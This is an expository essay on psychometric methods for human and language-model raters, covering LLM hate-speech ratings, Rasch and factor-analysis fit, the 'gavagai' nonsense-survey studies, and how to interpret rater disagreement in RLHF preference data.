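In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave the same ten questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They built one scale from the models' answers about 5,990 comments. The hatefulness scores on this scale had a rank correlation of 0.916 with those on the human scale.

Invariance also requires the questions to keep the same positions relative to one another on the scale. Psychometricians test this by estimating each question's difficulty separately in different groups. *A Rasch and factor analysis of the Functional Assessment of Cancer Therapy-General*, a study of a questionnaire for cancer patients, looked for differences of 0.5 logits or more. Since the human and model scales have different zero points, Sachdeva and Boudol aligned them at the sentiment question and compared the other questions'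 distances from it.

The questions about respect, insult and attack had similar spacing on the human and model scales, but those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the model scale. Greater consistency in the models' ratings can't explain this, because it would have spread out the milder questions too. The models had a higher threshold than people for answering "yes" to the most severe questions.

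Two comments show how people and models differed. One insulted an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65 per cent of people rated it as dehumanising, compared with 22 per cent of the models. The other described violence against disabled people. About 88 per cent of both groups rated it as violent, but 75 per cent of people and only 11 per cent of models rated it as calling for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models interpreted the severe questions more literally than people did. But the models labelled comments as hate speech more readily than expected, perhaps because of their safety training.

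The comments keep their order despite this, because each score combines ten answers. A comment that people call genocidal and models only call violent will still be near the top of both scales. A rank correlation of 0.916 therefore doesn't mean that people and models are interchangeable. A moderator who removed every comment that raters found dehumanising would remove different comments depending on whether the raters were people or models.

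Severity shows the same pattern. With hatefulness and question difficulty fixed at their human values, all nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they were more likely to give answers indicating hatefulness. But they were generally more severe on dehumanisation, violence and genocide than their overall severity would predict, so no single severity correction could make their answers match people's.

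### Agreement on a badly working scale

Most of the questions had five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The thresholds between them should rise, so that each step towards "strongly agree" requires a more hateful comment. If a question had three answers, with the first threshold at 1 and the second at −1, the middle answer would never be the most likely one. A comment halfway between the thresholds would get each extreme answer with a probability of 42 per cent and the middle one with a probability of 16 per cent.

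The models' thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order in this way, but their answers agreed well, with an alpha of 0.76 for violence and 0.72 for dehumanisation. Raters who all jump from one extreme to the other at about the same point will agree closely even if they rarely use the options in between, so high agreement does not guarantee that the five options distinguish five levels.

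This is a fault in the questions more than a difference between people and models. The researchers had already reduced the human answers to these three questions to two options. They did this for the genocide question because its thresholds did not work for people either.

### Severity that depends on the target

A rater may also be severe about some responses and lenient about others, which psychometricians call *differential rater functioning*. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues looked for it among the corpus's human raters in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (2022). They fitted separate models to comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, kept the question difficulties fixed, and compared each rater's severity between the two models.

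For the median Black rater, the odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97. Only the gap between the two groups means much, because separate fits cannot distinguish between one set of comments being more hateful and all raters being less severe towards it. The gap is about 0.38 logits, which is small on a scale from about −8 to 5, but it still means that a human panel with a different make-up would score some comments differently. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling this "bias" because the data do not show which group is right.

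Sachdeva and Boudol added a term $\beta_{jm}$ to the many-facet Rasch model to represent language model $j$'s extra severity towards comments that target group $m$. Of 126 such terms, 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine language models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful. Because the values of $\theta$ come from human scores, a nonzero $\beta_{jm}$ shows only that the language model differs from the human raters, who may themselves have been too lenient towards anti-Muslim comments.

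The effect of question order is easier to call an error, because the order has nothing to do with the comment. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the questions so that genocide came first, most models became more severe, meaning that their odds of moving to a more hateful answer fell. The change was significant only for the four least capable models, whose odds fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. The test used only 70 comments, so it could easily have missed smaller effects in the stronger models.

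### Why the hate speech scales agree better

The written theory is one possible reason for the closer agreement, but the two studies differ in many other ways.

| | SummEval | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Three experts and five crowd workers | Thousands of crowd workers |
| Model raters | 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters | Nine larger models, including GPT-5.4 |
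| Responses | Summaries of 100 news articles | Comments chosen to range from supportive to genocidal |
| Model's task | One criterion per request | All ten questions in one request |
| Rank correlation | 0.37, or 0.69 for experts and larger models | 0.916 |

The theory probably helped, because it arranges the questions in a sequence, and a comment that calls for genocide will nearly always be insulting too. SummEval defines each criterion but has no theory of how they combine into one quality, and a coherent summary can easily be false. Two panels can then rank the responses differently just because they spread their scores differently. The experts' average score for factual consistency was above 4.8 out of 5 for 12 of the 17 systems that Fabbri and colleagues list, so consistency did little to separate those 12. If the language models spread their consistency scores more widely, consistency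 would count for more in their ranking.

But the theory also led Kennedy and colleagues to collect comments from the whole range, and a wider range raises the correlation between panels even if raters agree no better. Suppose each panel's score is the sum of a part both panels share and an independent part with a variance of 1. If the shared part has a variance of 10, the panels correlate at 10/11, or 0.91. If the responses are more alike, the shared part might have a variance of only 1, and the correlation would fall to 0.50. Almost anyone can see that a death threat is more hateful than a friendly greeting, but two competent summaries of one article may be hard to tell apart.

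Sachdeva and Boudol also kept only comments for which at least 75 per cent of the human raters agreed on the target group, which probably removed some of the most confusing ones. Because their models answered all ten questions together, a halo effect may have helped the models' scores form a single scale.

Agreement between human and model raters can depend heavily on the property being judged, even when the rest of the design stays the same. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared average human ratings with average ratings from a panel of language models on 300 samples of behaviour from 25 models. The correlation was 0.60 for how guarded the behaviour was but only 0.14 for how deferential it was. The paper describes this as a gradient of concreteness, with higher agreement on more concrete properties, though noisier ratings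 of deference would also lower the correlation. If concreteness is the reason, Kennedy and colleagues' theory may have helped mainly by turning the vague idea of hatefulness into questions about things a rater can point to in the text.

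## What does a good model fit show?

The hate speech questions are about things a rater can point to in a comment. But the psychometrician Andrew Maul showed in 2017 that meaningless questions can also pass the usual statistical checks. Arias et al. (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, describe Maul's three surveys and try to explain the results.

The first survey, of 400 people, adapted a questionnaire about whether intelligence can change. Maul replaced "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai", so that one of the eight statements became "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". The second survey used lorem ipsum placeholder text as its statements. The third had no statements, only their numbers.

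| What people saw | Common variance explained | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about "gavagai" | 99%, by two correlated factors | 0.91 |
| Scrambled Latin | 92%, by one factor | 0.96 |
| Numbers without statements | 98%, by one factor | 0.96 |

A factor is a latent variable that accounts for the correlations between answers, and common variance is the variation the answers share. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability, rises with the number of questions and the average correlation between them. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7. With eight questions, an alpha of 0.96 requires an average correlation of about 0.75.

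The gavagai scores also correlated at 0.41 with scores on the original questionnaire, the kind of result researchers often present as evidence of validity. Maul concluded that we should expect favourable results like these from survey answers by default, so they are weak evidence that a survey measures anything.

Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017) replied in *How to Measure Nothing* that the results are less damaging than they look. Reliability and factor analysis depend only on the correlations between answers, so several versions of the same question will score well on both, whatever people think the question means. In the third survey the questions were identical, so people could have picked any answer to the first one and repeated it to be consistent.

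They may also have given "gavagai" their own meaning. If one person took it to mean confidence and another kindness, each could answer all eight statements consistently. The scores would then reflect real beliefs about whether a trait can change, but the trait would differ from person to person.

Rhemtulla and colleagues also point out that researchers usually have to drop and reword questions before a scale works well, so good results are not automatic. But they accept that the standard checks assume the questions target the intended attribute and are not designed to detect when they don't.

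### What people took "gavagai" to mean

Arias et al. repeated the first survey with 610 people, who then answered the original questions about intelligence and said whether they had given "gavagai" a meaning. Of the 610, 81.3 per cent said they had.

| Meaning given to "gavagai" | People | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation with answers about intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 77 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
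| Personality | 109 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Something else | 310 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Nothing | 114 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

This strongly supports the idea that people supplied their own meanings. But they reported the meaning only after seeing the intelligence questions, which may have suggested an answer. That could have put some people in the wrong group, but it could not have changed their earlier answers about gavagai.

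The people who gave the word no meaning also made the full sample appear to have two factors. Half of the statements imply that gavagai can change and half that it can't, so someone who agrees with everything contradicts themselves. In this group, habits like agreeing with everything accounted for 69 per cent of the common variance. In each of the other groups, one factor was enough, even among the 310 people whose interpretations had little in common.

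### One factor from three habits

In the second study, Arias et al. removed the helpful context and asked 548 people how accurately seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. The same people rated themselves on seven real adjectives for extraversion, such as "bold" and "talkative".

A one-factor model scored 0.99 for the invented adjectives on a fit index where 1 is the best value. It scored only 0.85 for the real adjectives, probably because extraversion has several parts and "assertive" is closer to "bold" than to "talkative". A third set of seven meaningful but unrelated questions produced no factor, so the method can give a negative result. That was an easy test, though, because the questions came from a scale whose author had chosen them for their low correlations.

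Arias et al. then compared the one-factor model with models that sort people into separate groups. They used BIC, which balances fit against the number of parameters and is lower for better models. The one-factor model had a lower BIC than the three-group model for the real adjectives (10,063 against 10,464), but a much higher one for the invented adjectives (8,749 against 7,701).

About 41 per cent of people gave answers close to "very inaccurate", 8 per cent stayed near the middle of the scale, and 51 per cent spread their answers more widely. These are different ways of answering, and they don't form three levels of one trait. (Some may be quite sensible, since "very inaccurate" is a reasonable response to being called cethonit.)

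A short calculation shows why one factor can still fit. Suppose that people in group $c$ give an average answer of $\mu_c$ to every question and that their answers otherwise vary independently. For any two questions $a$ and $b$, the covariance is then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_a,X_b)=\operatorname{Var}(\mu_c)$$

For example, if 40 per cent of people average 1 on every question and 60 per cent average 3, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 2², or 0.96, for every pair of questions. A single factor that affects all the questions equally can produce the same covariances. Factor analysis uses only these covariances, so it cannot distinguish two groups of people from a single factor.

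The same could happen with ratings of AI outputs. If raters typically give refusals a 2, plain paragraphs a 3 and bulleted lists a 4, one factor will fit their scores very well, but θ will mostly reflect the response's format.

Another of the study's comparisons would be easy to repeat on such ratings. The graded response model assumes that a higher score always indicates more of the latent variable. Arias et al. compared it with a nominal model, which assumes no order among the scores. The graded model did better for the real adjectives and much worse for the invented ones.

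### A bias that every rater shares

In preference data, raters take the place of the survey questions. If raters each had their own idea of quality, they would order the responses differently and a model with one latent quality would fit badly. A habit that all raters share, such as rewarding length, would make their orderings more similar and improve the fit.

To see this, take the many-facet Rasch model with one criterion and one set of thresholds, and use $i$ for the response and $j$ for the rater. Suppose that each response has a true quality $q_i$, but every rater also adds the same bias $b_i$ for its length:

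$$\log\frac{P_{ijk}}{P_{ij(k-1)}}=q_i+b_i-\rho_j-\tau_k$$

If we define $\theta_i=q_i+b_i$, this becomes

$$\log\frac{P_{ijk}}{P_{ij(k-1)}}=\theta_i-\rho_j-\tau_k$$

This is exactly the model that the analyst fits. It fits perfectly, and its θ includes the bias.

The severity $\rho_j$ cannot account for $b_i$, because a rater's severity is the same for every response while the bias varies by response. Giving raters different discriminations doesn't separate quality from bias either, since $\alpha_j(q_i+b_i-\rho_j)$ multiplies both by the same amount. In comparisons, severity cancels but the difference in bias between the two responses, $b_i-b_j$, remains.

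Suppose a short answer A has a quality of 1.0 and no bias, and a long answer B has a quality of 0.5 and a bias of 1.0. The lenient rater from the earlier example, with a severity of −0.8, passes A 86 per cent of the time and B 91 per cent. The harsh rater, with a severity of 1.2, passes A 45 per cent of the time and B 57 per cent. The model correctly estimates that the raters' severities differ by 2, but it places B 0.5 above A when B's quality is actually 0.5 lower.

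As in the BARP model, adding a term for length does not by itself separate length from quality. That requires either an assumption, such as that the two are unrelated, or an experiment that varies length independently.

Shared bias can even improve the usual statistics. If quality has a variance of 1 and the estimates have an error variance of 0.5, separation reliability is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Adding a shared bias with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to quality raises reliability to 2/2.5, or 0.80, but lowers the correlation between θ and quality from 1 to 0.71.

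Fit statistics respond only to differences between raters. Suppose nine raters add one logit for each unit of response length and a tenth ignores length. The fitted θ will include a length bonus of roughly 0.9 per unit, so the nine will depart from the model by about 0.1 per unit and the tenth by 0.9. Removing the worst-fitting rater will then remove the only one who judged quality alone.

### Is quality a quantity or only an order?

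Another dispute about fit concerns the distances between scores. Picking the best of several responses requires only their order. Reinforcement learning, however, uses the scores as rewards and raises their average, so the distances matter too. Suppose one language model's responses always score 1, while half of another's score 0 and half score 2.5. The second model has the higher average, 1.25. If we change 2.5 to 1.8, the responses stay in the same order, but the second model's average falls to 0.9, below the first's.

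Weight is a quantity because two lumps of clay pressed together weigh as much as the two separately. Two answers can't be combined in a way that adds their qualities. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer present a way around this using additive conjoint measurement, a theory that Luce and Tukey published in 1964. The theory looks at how two factors jointly affect an outcome. If the outcome can be rescaled, without changing the order of the results, so that every result is the sum of one number for each factor, then distances along both factors are meaningful.

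The Rasch model has this form because the log-odds of a pass equal quality minus severity. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval*, an article from the Rasch school, calls the model "necessary and sufficient" for turning ordinal counts into linear measures. Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, argue that anyone who talks of "more" or "less" of something has already treated it as a dimension, which the model then measures in additive units. But "more" and "less" establish only an order, which does not guarantee that such units exist.

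The following pass rates show the difference.

| Response | Harsh rater | Middling rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 35% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 65% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 80% |

All three raters put C first and A last, and all three responses do best with the lenient rater. But no additive model fits these rates. A does better with the middling rater than B does with the harsh one, so in an additive model the difference in severity between those raters must exceed the difference in quality between A and B. B also does better with the lenient rater than C does with the middling one, so the difference in severity between the lenient and middling raters must exceed the difference in quality between B and C. Together, these inequalities imply that A should do better with the lenient rater than C does with the harsh one, but A's rate is 45 per cent and C's is 50. This requirement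 is called double cancellation because B and the middling rater cancel when we add the two inequalities.

Perline and colleagues tested this condition on nine yes/no facts about 490 released prisoners, such as whether they had finished school and whether their offence involved stealing a car. The Rasch model's overall fit statistic was 0.91, slightly better than the expected value of 1. But 24 per cent of the informative three-by-three tables violated double cancellation, compared with 11 per cent for an intelligence test that Georg Rasch had used. Some violations must be due to chance, since the proportions came from groups of only 15 to 86 people. However, a more specific test also showed misfit that the overall statistic had not detected, because the difficulty of six of the nine facts differed between low and high scorers.

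### Michell's objections and the Rasch paradox

The psychologist Joel Michell has spent decades on the question of whether psychological attributes are quantities, and he thinks psychometricians have hardly tried to answer it. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he objects that they assume attributes are quantities, never list this among their assumptions, and blame something else when a model fails. Good fit does little to persuade him, because analysts usually discard test questions that fit badly until the rest conform. With enough effort, they could find questions to fit almost any model.

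Borsboom and Mellenbergh answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004). They agree that model fit tests whether an attribute is a quantity only in combination with the model's other assumptions, but say that this is how testing works throughout science. They also deny that a quantity has to produce additive data. For example, a question might mislead very intelligent people into looking for a complicated answer, which would violate additivity even if intelligence were a quantity. Raters with different discriminations can also violate additivity, so a failed cancellation test is not decisive evidence against a quantity.

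Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replied that data can fit a Rasch model even when the attribute has only an order. One example, a set of questions based on Piaget's stages of development, is not conclusive, because a theory that specifies only an order doesn't rule out that the attribute is quantitative. The better argument in the reply is that the distances come entirely from an assumption about error.

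If raters never made mistakes or disagreed, A would always beat B and B would always beat C. The votes would give us the order of the three responses but not the distances between them. Reducing error therefore destroys the information about distance, a result known as the Rasch paradox. Michell compares it to seeing planets around a star through a haze. If the planets disappeared when the haze cleared, we would suspect that the haze had created them.

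Sijtsma and Emons, in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, deny that the paradox exists and say that the argument confuses formal models with response processes and data. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, argues that it is real. I think noise can legitimately reveal distances. A balance that only tips left or right shows which of two weights is heavier. If gusts of wind sometimes tip it the wrong way, how often it tips left also shows how much the weights differ, provided we know how strong the gusts are.

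Nobody knows in advance how errors in votes are distributed. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic distribution. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and C beats D 88 per cent of the time, the model makes the gap between C and D twice as large as the gap between A and B. If errors instead followed a Cauchy distribution, in which very large errors are much more common, it would be almost three times as large.

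Chains of comparisons can help decide between such assumptions, because the gaps have to add up. If A beats B and B beats C 73 per cent of the time each, A should beat C 88 per cent of the time under the Bradley–Terry model but only 84 per cent under the Cauchy version. With 1,000 votes on A against C, the standard error is about one percentage point, so an analyst could tell the two models apart. Michell's objection is therefore weaker for data with many comparisons among the same responses than for ordinary preference data, which often have only two responses per prompt.

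Even then, the evidence would come from the pattern of votes. Michell considers cancellation tests second best for a similar reason. He wants a theory of what would make one level of an attribute exactly twice another, and no such theory exists for the quality of an answer.

*In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* (Graves, 2003) offers Rasch analysts two ways to respond. They can claim only that an attribute is close enough to a quantity for practical use, since any exact hypothesis will fail with enough data. Engineers use Newtonian mechanics to build bridges in the same way. Or they can define an ideal quantity within the model and ask how much of the data it explains, as someone might describe a piano string's vibration as a pure sine wave. The first claim can still be refuted if the analyst says in advance how much misfit is too much. In the second approach, the quantity exists by definition,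 so a good fit shows only that it is a useful description.

### Which claims a good fit supports

Fit bears more directly on the summary claim than on the other three claims about latent quality. The summary claim is that the scores predict how a pool of raters would vote, and the best evidence for it is accurate prediction of votes that the analyst did not use to fit the model. A shared bias or a mixture of habits does not count against this claim, because the new votes will contain them too.

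A good fit can also support the claim that there is a single dimension, but only if the data could have revealed a second. Each rater must have made enough judgements, and the analyst must have compared the model with rival models and kept the raters who disagreed. The claim is about order, so it can hold even if the distances mean nothing, as in the table of pass rates.

A good fit provides almost no evidence about the common-cause claim. Responses to the invented adjectives seem to have come from several unrelated habits, yet they fitted a single factor better than responses to the real adjectives did. A good fit provides no evidence about the goodness claim, because for any shared bias $b_i$, a model of $q_i+b_i$ fits exactly as well as a model of $q_i$ would if the raters had no bias.

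## Are dissenting raters mistaken, or do they want something else?

An analyst who tests for a single dimension has to keep the raters who disagree with the rest. How to treat them afterwards depends on why they disagree. A mistaken rater would vote differently on learning what they had missed, for example that an answer cites a court case that does not exist, while a rater who wants something else would not. The analyst often cannot tell from the votes alone which kind of rater cast them.

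### Sixty raters and forty raters

Suppose 100 raters each compare many pairs of answers, and every pair contains a detailed answer and a short one. Sixty raters choose the detailed answer 88 per cent of the time, and the other forty choose the short one just as often.

One analyst fits a single latent quality and lets each rater's discrimination be negative, while another fits two groups of raters, each with its own scores.

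| Raters | One quality: discrimination × gap | Two groups: gap in the group's own scores | Predicted votes for the detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Forty | −1 × 2 = −2 | −2 | 12% |

The two models give every rater the same log-odds on every pair, so they have the same likelihood, which is the probability a fitted model assigns to the recorded votes. More votes of the same kind would leave the likelihoods equal, so they couldn't show whether a rater's −2 describes an adversary or a person who likes short answers.

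The choice of name matters a great deal in training. The first analyst's scores put detailed answers 2 ahead, because the fit counts every vote the forty cast for a short answer as evidence for the detailed one. A language model trained on those scores would learn to write at length for everybody. (If every sign were reversed, the sixty would be the adversaries.) Detailed answers win 58 per cent of the votes, so a Bradley–Terry model with no rater terms would put them only 0.31 ahead, a score that describes none of the 100 raters. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on adjusting reward models to individual raters, makes the same objection to pooling.

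The two models can fit the data differently if the forty agree with the sixty about something else. Suppose there is a third answer that is short and false, and all 100 raters prefer the short, correct answer to it 88 per cent of the time. The forty now need a discrimination of −1 for length and 1 for accuracy, but the first model allows each rater only one value. The two-group model therefore fits better, which is good evidence that the forty are not simply reversing their answers. They could still be wrong about length, for instance if the detailed answers contain a warning that readers need and the forty skipped it.

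### What the raters are for

Whether the forty are wrong also depends on what the developer wanted from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: they may extend the developers' own judgement, supply evidence, or have the authority to decide. The evidence may concern a fact or a community's preferences, and this difference matters as much as the one between roles.

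| What raters supply | Are the forty wrong? | Correct for severity? | Weight by reliability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' judgement | Yes, if the developers want detail | Yes, relative to the developers | Yes, by agreement with the developers |
| Evidence about a fact | Only if the fact favours detail | Yes | Yes, by accuracy |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | No | Only to allow for who scored what | No, apart from removing careless votes |
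| Authority to decide | No | Only to equalise influence | No |

Raters can stand in for developers who lack the time to read every response. OpenAI took this view in its 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. Reliability then means agreement with the developers, who have to label some responses themselves to measure it. RGPO, which cleans training data with the Dawid–Skene model, measures agreement with an inferred consensus of the raters, which may be quite different from the developers' judgement. Severity estimates need the same care, because their zero point is usually the panel's average rather than the developers' standard.

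Rater models work best when ratings are evidence about a fact. If raters are judging whether an answer gives the right dose of a drug, the right dose doesn't depend on how strict a rater is, and more accurate raters deserve more weight.

The same calculation misrepresents a community's preferences. Suppose that 100 raters split 60 to 40 on whether a word is offensive. If each is right with probability 0.6 and their errors are independent, the odds for the majority's answer are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Those odds would be sensible if the question were factual, but as a summary of opinion they make a divided public look nearly unanimous. Subtracting severity can cause a similar distortion, since people who take offence easily are part of the community. The adjustment still helps if easily offended and more relaxed raters scored different sets of responses, because it can estimate how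 the whole panel would have scored each set.

Under the authority role, a representative group decides, like a small legislature, and its decisions give the developers a reason to act even if they match no independent standard. Giving dissenters less weight would take away part of their vote. Coyne adds that measures of agreement between raters are inappropriate here, because nobody should expect representatives of a divided public to agree. A developer could still defensibly rescale scores to give raters equal influence, since a rater who uses only 1s and 7s moves an average more than one who stays between 3 and 5. The rescaling would be for fairness and wouldn't imply that either rater had made an error.

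Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements for separate qualities and choosing a role for each. Developers could set the style, raters with relevant knowledge could check facts, and a representative panel could decide when a model should decline a political question. This is good advice, but most preference data record only one overall choice, so a single $r$ mixes judgements that call for different treatment. In the PRISM example about South Africa's president, one vote covers both the correct name, which is a matter of fact, and the caveat, which is largely a matter of style.

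Unclear instructions add to the problem. OpenAI asked the InstructGPT raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not make clear whether they should apply company policy, public standards or their own. Coyne suggests that vagueness of this kind may partly explain the low agreement in preference data. Some dissenting raters may have applied a different standard from the majority.

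### Votes without a settled preference

Some votes may be neither errors nor expressions of a lasting preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research to describe two such cases. One is the *non-attitude*, an answer from someone who has no opinion. Converse (1964) found that people who were asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random answers. The other is the *constructed preference*, which a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. People sometimes choose option A over option B and then score B higher, which is hard to explain if their preference was fixed.

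Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks: repeating a question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing a rater's answers to related questions. A rater with settled preferences should pass all four. The checks cannot reveal when raters interpret a criterion differently from one another but each does so consistently. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can both pass every check and still disagree.

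In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same prompt and response differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

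These labels are less informative than they look. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish the two mainly by whether the content gives anyone a reason to have a preference, so their finding that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude follows largely from the definition. PRISM participants also saw up to four responses side by side in the opening turn, so someone with a stable ranking of responses could still score the same greeting high next to poor replies and low next to good ones.

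The results for rewording are stronger. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, people's ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts, which usually indicates that the choice of raters matters. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive. Part of this gap may be an artefact of the scale. Two scores above 90 cannot differ by 15 points, so someone who scores nearly every prompt that high will be classed as consistent, however little thought they give to each prompt.

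Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a model with more rater parameters could describe such data, but object that it would treat an empty answer and a context-dependent one as different amounts of the same noise. They also argue that the raters were not merely inattentive, because the inconsistencies remained among people who had passed attention checks. They concede that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better than another.

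### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest that gives some idea of how stable comparisons are. People compared two answers to each of their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Same response preferred three days later |
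|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Random answers would have matched less than 50 per cent of the time, because participants could also call the two responses about the same. If they did so at the main study's rate of 18 per cent, a random second answer would match the first 41 per cent of the time, so the choices were not purely random. Leaving ties aside, 68 per cent is what we would expect if people chose their favoured response four times out of five, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

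The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences is plausible but uncertain, because its standard error is about 11 points even if we ignore that just ten people made all the judgements. How far an answer should draw on personal information may also be an unusually unsettled question.

Retests become much more useful alongside votes from different people on the same pair. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous votes between two options cannot reveal the source of a disagreement. A 50–50 split could come from people who all choose at random, from two camps that never waver, or from people who think the responses are equal but have to pick one. Repeated votes can isolate the lasting part:

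$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two raters disagree about a pair, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater's two votes on the same pair disagree. The quantity τ measures how much raters' long-run tendencies differ. It is the variance across raters of the difference between a rater's chance of choosing one response and their chance of choosing the other.

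In the sixty-forty example, two raters picked at random disagree 49 per cent of the time, but a rater asked twice disagrees with their earlier vote only 21 per cent of the time. If each of the 100 raters instead had a 58 per cent chance of choosing the detailed answer, both figures would be 49 per cent. The formula assumes that a rater's second vote does not depend on the first, so raters who remember and repeat their earlier answers will make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

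In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. No repeated rating moved by more than one point. Agreement between people was much weaker, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity. The raters may well have had different but stable ideas of what makes two texts similar.

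Lasting disagreement still doesn't prove a legitimate preference, because a rater with a firm false belief will repeat the same mistake every time. Saravanan and colleagues point out that τ also includes stable differences in how people interpret the task.

### Models with several latent preferences

If disagreement does last, an analyst can give the model more than one ordering. A *mixture* assumes several hidden groups, each with its own score for every response. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use this version:

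$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\epsilon_k}{2}+(1-\epsilon_k)\,\sigma(r_{ik}-r_{jk})\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of votes from group $k$, and $r_{ik}$ is the latent quality of response $i$ for that group. With probability $\epsilon_k$, the choice is a coin toss. The sixty–forty example has two groups with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, quality gaps of 2 and −2, and no coin tosses. *MiCRo* (2025), a method for personalised reward models, also lets the shares depend on the prompt, so a group could have a substantial share for medical questions and a tiny one for poems.

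Both models assign a hidden group to each vote, not to each rater. A share of 0.4 could therefore mean that 40 per cent of raters always want short answers, or that every rater wants them 40 per cent of the time. The groups can also be impossible to recover because, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, different mixtures can predict exactly the same votes. Two groups can almost always be recovered if raters compare every pair among at least five responses, but many preference datasets have fewer responses than that for each prompt. Recording who cast each vote helps if the analyst assumes that each rater stays in one group.

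Another approach gives each rater a personal set of scores. To keep the number of unknowns manageable, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, build those scores from a few features that all raters share:

$$r_{si}=\sum_k(\bar w_k+\delta_{sk})\,x_{ik}$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in response $i$, $\bar w_k$ is the shared weight on that feature, and $\delta_{sk}$ is rater $s$'s departure from it. If detail is the only feature, the sixty have a total weight of 2 and the forty have −2. If the shared weight is set to the average, 0.4, the departures are 1.6 for the sixty and −2.4 for the forty.

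The most flexible option is a separate term for every combination of rater and response. With only one vote or score per combination, these terms could fit any data exactly, so analysts have to restrict them. In their hate speech study, Sachdeva and Boudol used one term for each combination of language model and criterion, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero.

### Do personal preferences predict votes?

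Eldagla and colleagues tested their personal terms on new votes from PRISM and from Community Alignment, a collection of preferences from five countries. They used 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each.

The shared weights correctly predicted about 67 per cent of new votes in Community Alignment, compared with 64 per cent for the reward model they started from. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the noise. In both datasets, scores fitted to one person predicted that person's votes no better than scores fitted to somebody else. Learning personal terms from five comparisons lowered accuracy by about a percentage point for people new to the system.

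The method can find strong personal preferences when they exist. Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial raters with conflicting tastes, and on one test a single set of scores was right 52 per cent of the time, while personal scores were right 91 per cent of the time. They also looked for raters whose whole ordering ran backwards, and found this in 13 of 1,000 fits when they allowed only one feature. Data like the sixty–forty example would have produced about 400.

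This is fairly strong evidence against large, simple divisions in these two datasets, but weaker evidence against personal taste in general. The features came from a reward model already trained to give one score per response, so they may contain little information about the qualities on which people differ. If the raters changed their votes as often as the ten people in the retest, even a perfect model would predict only about 80 per cent of votes. Preferences that the method missed could therefore account for some of the gap between 67 and 80 per cent.

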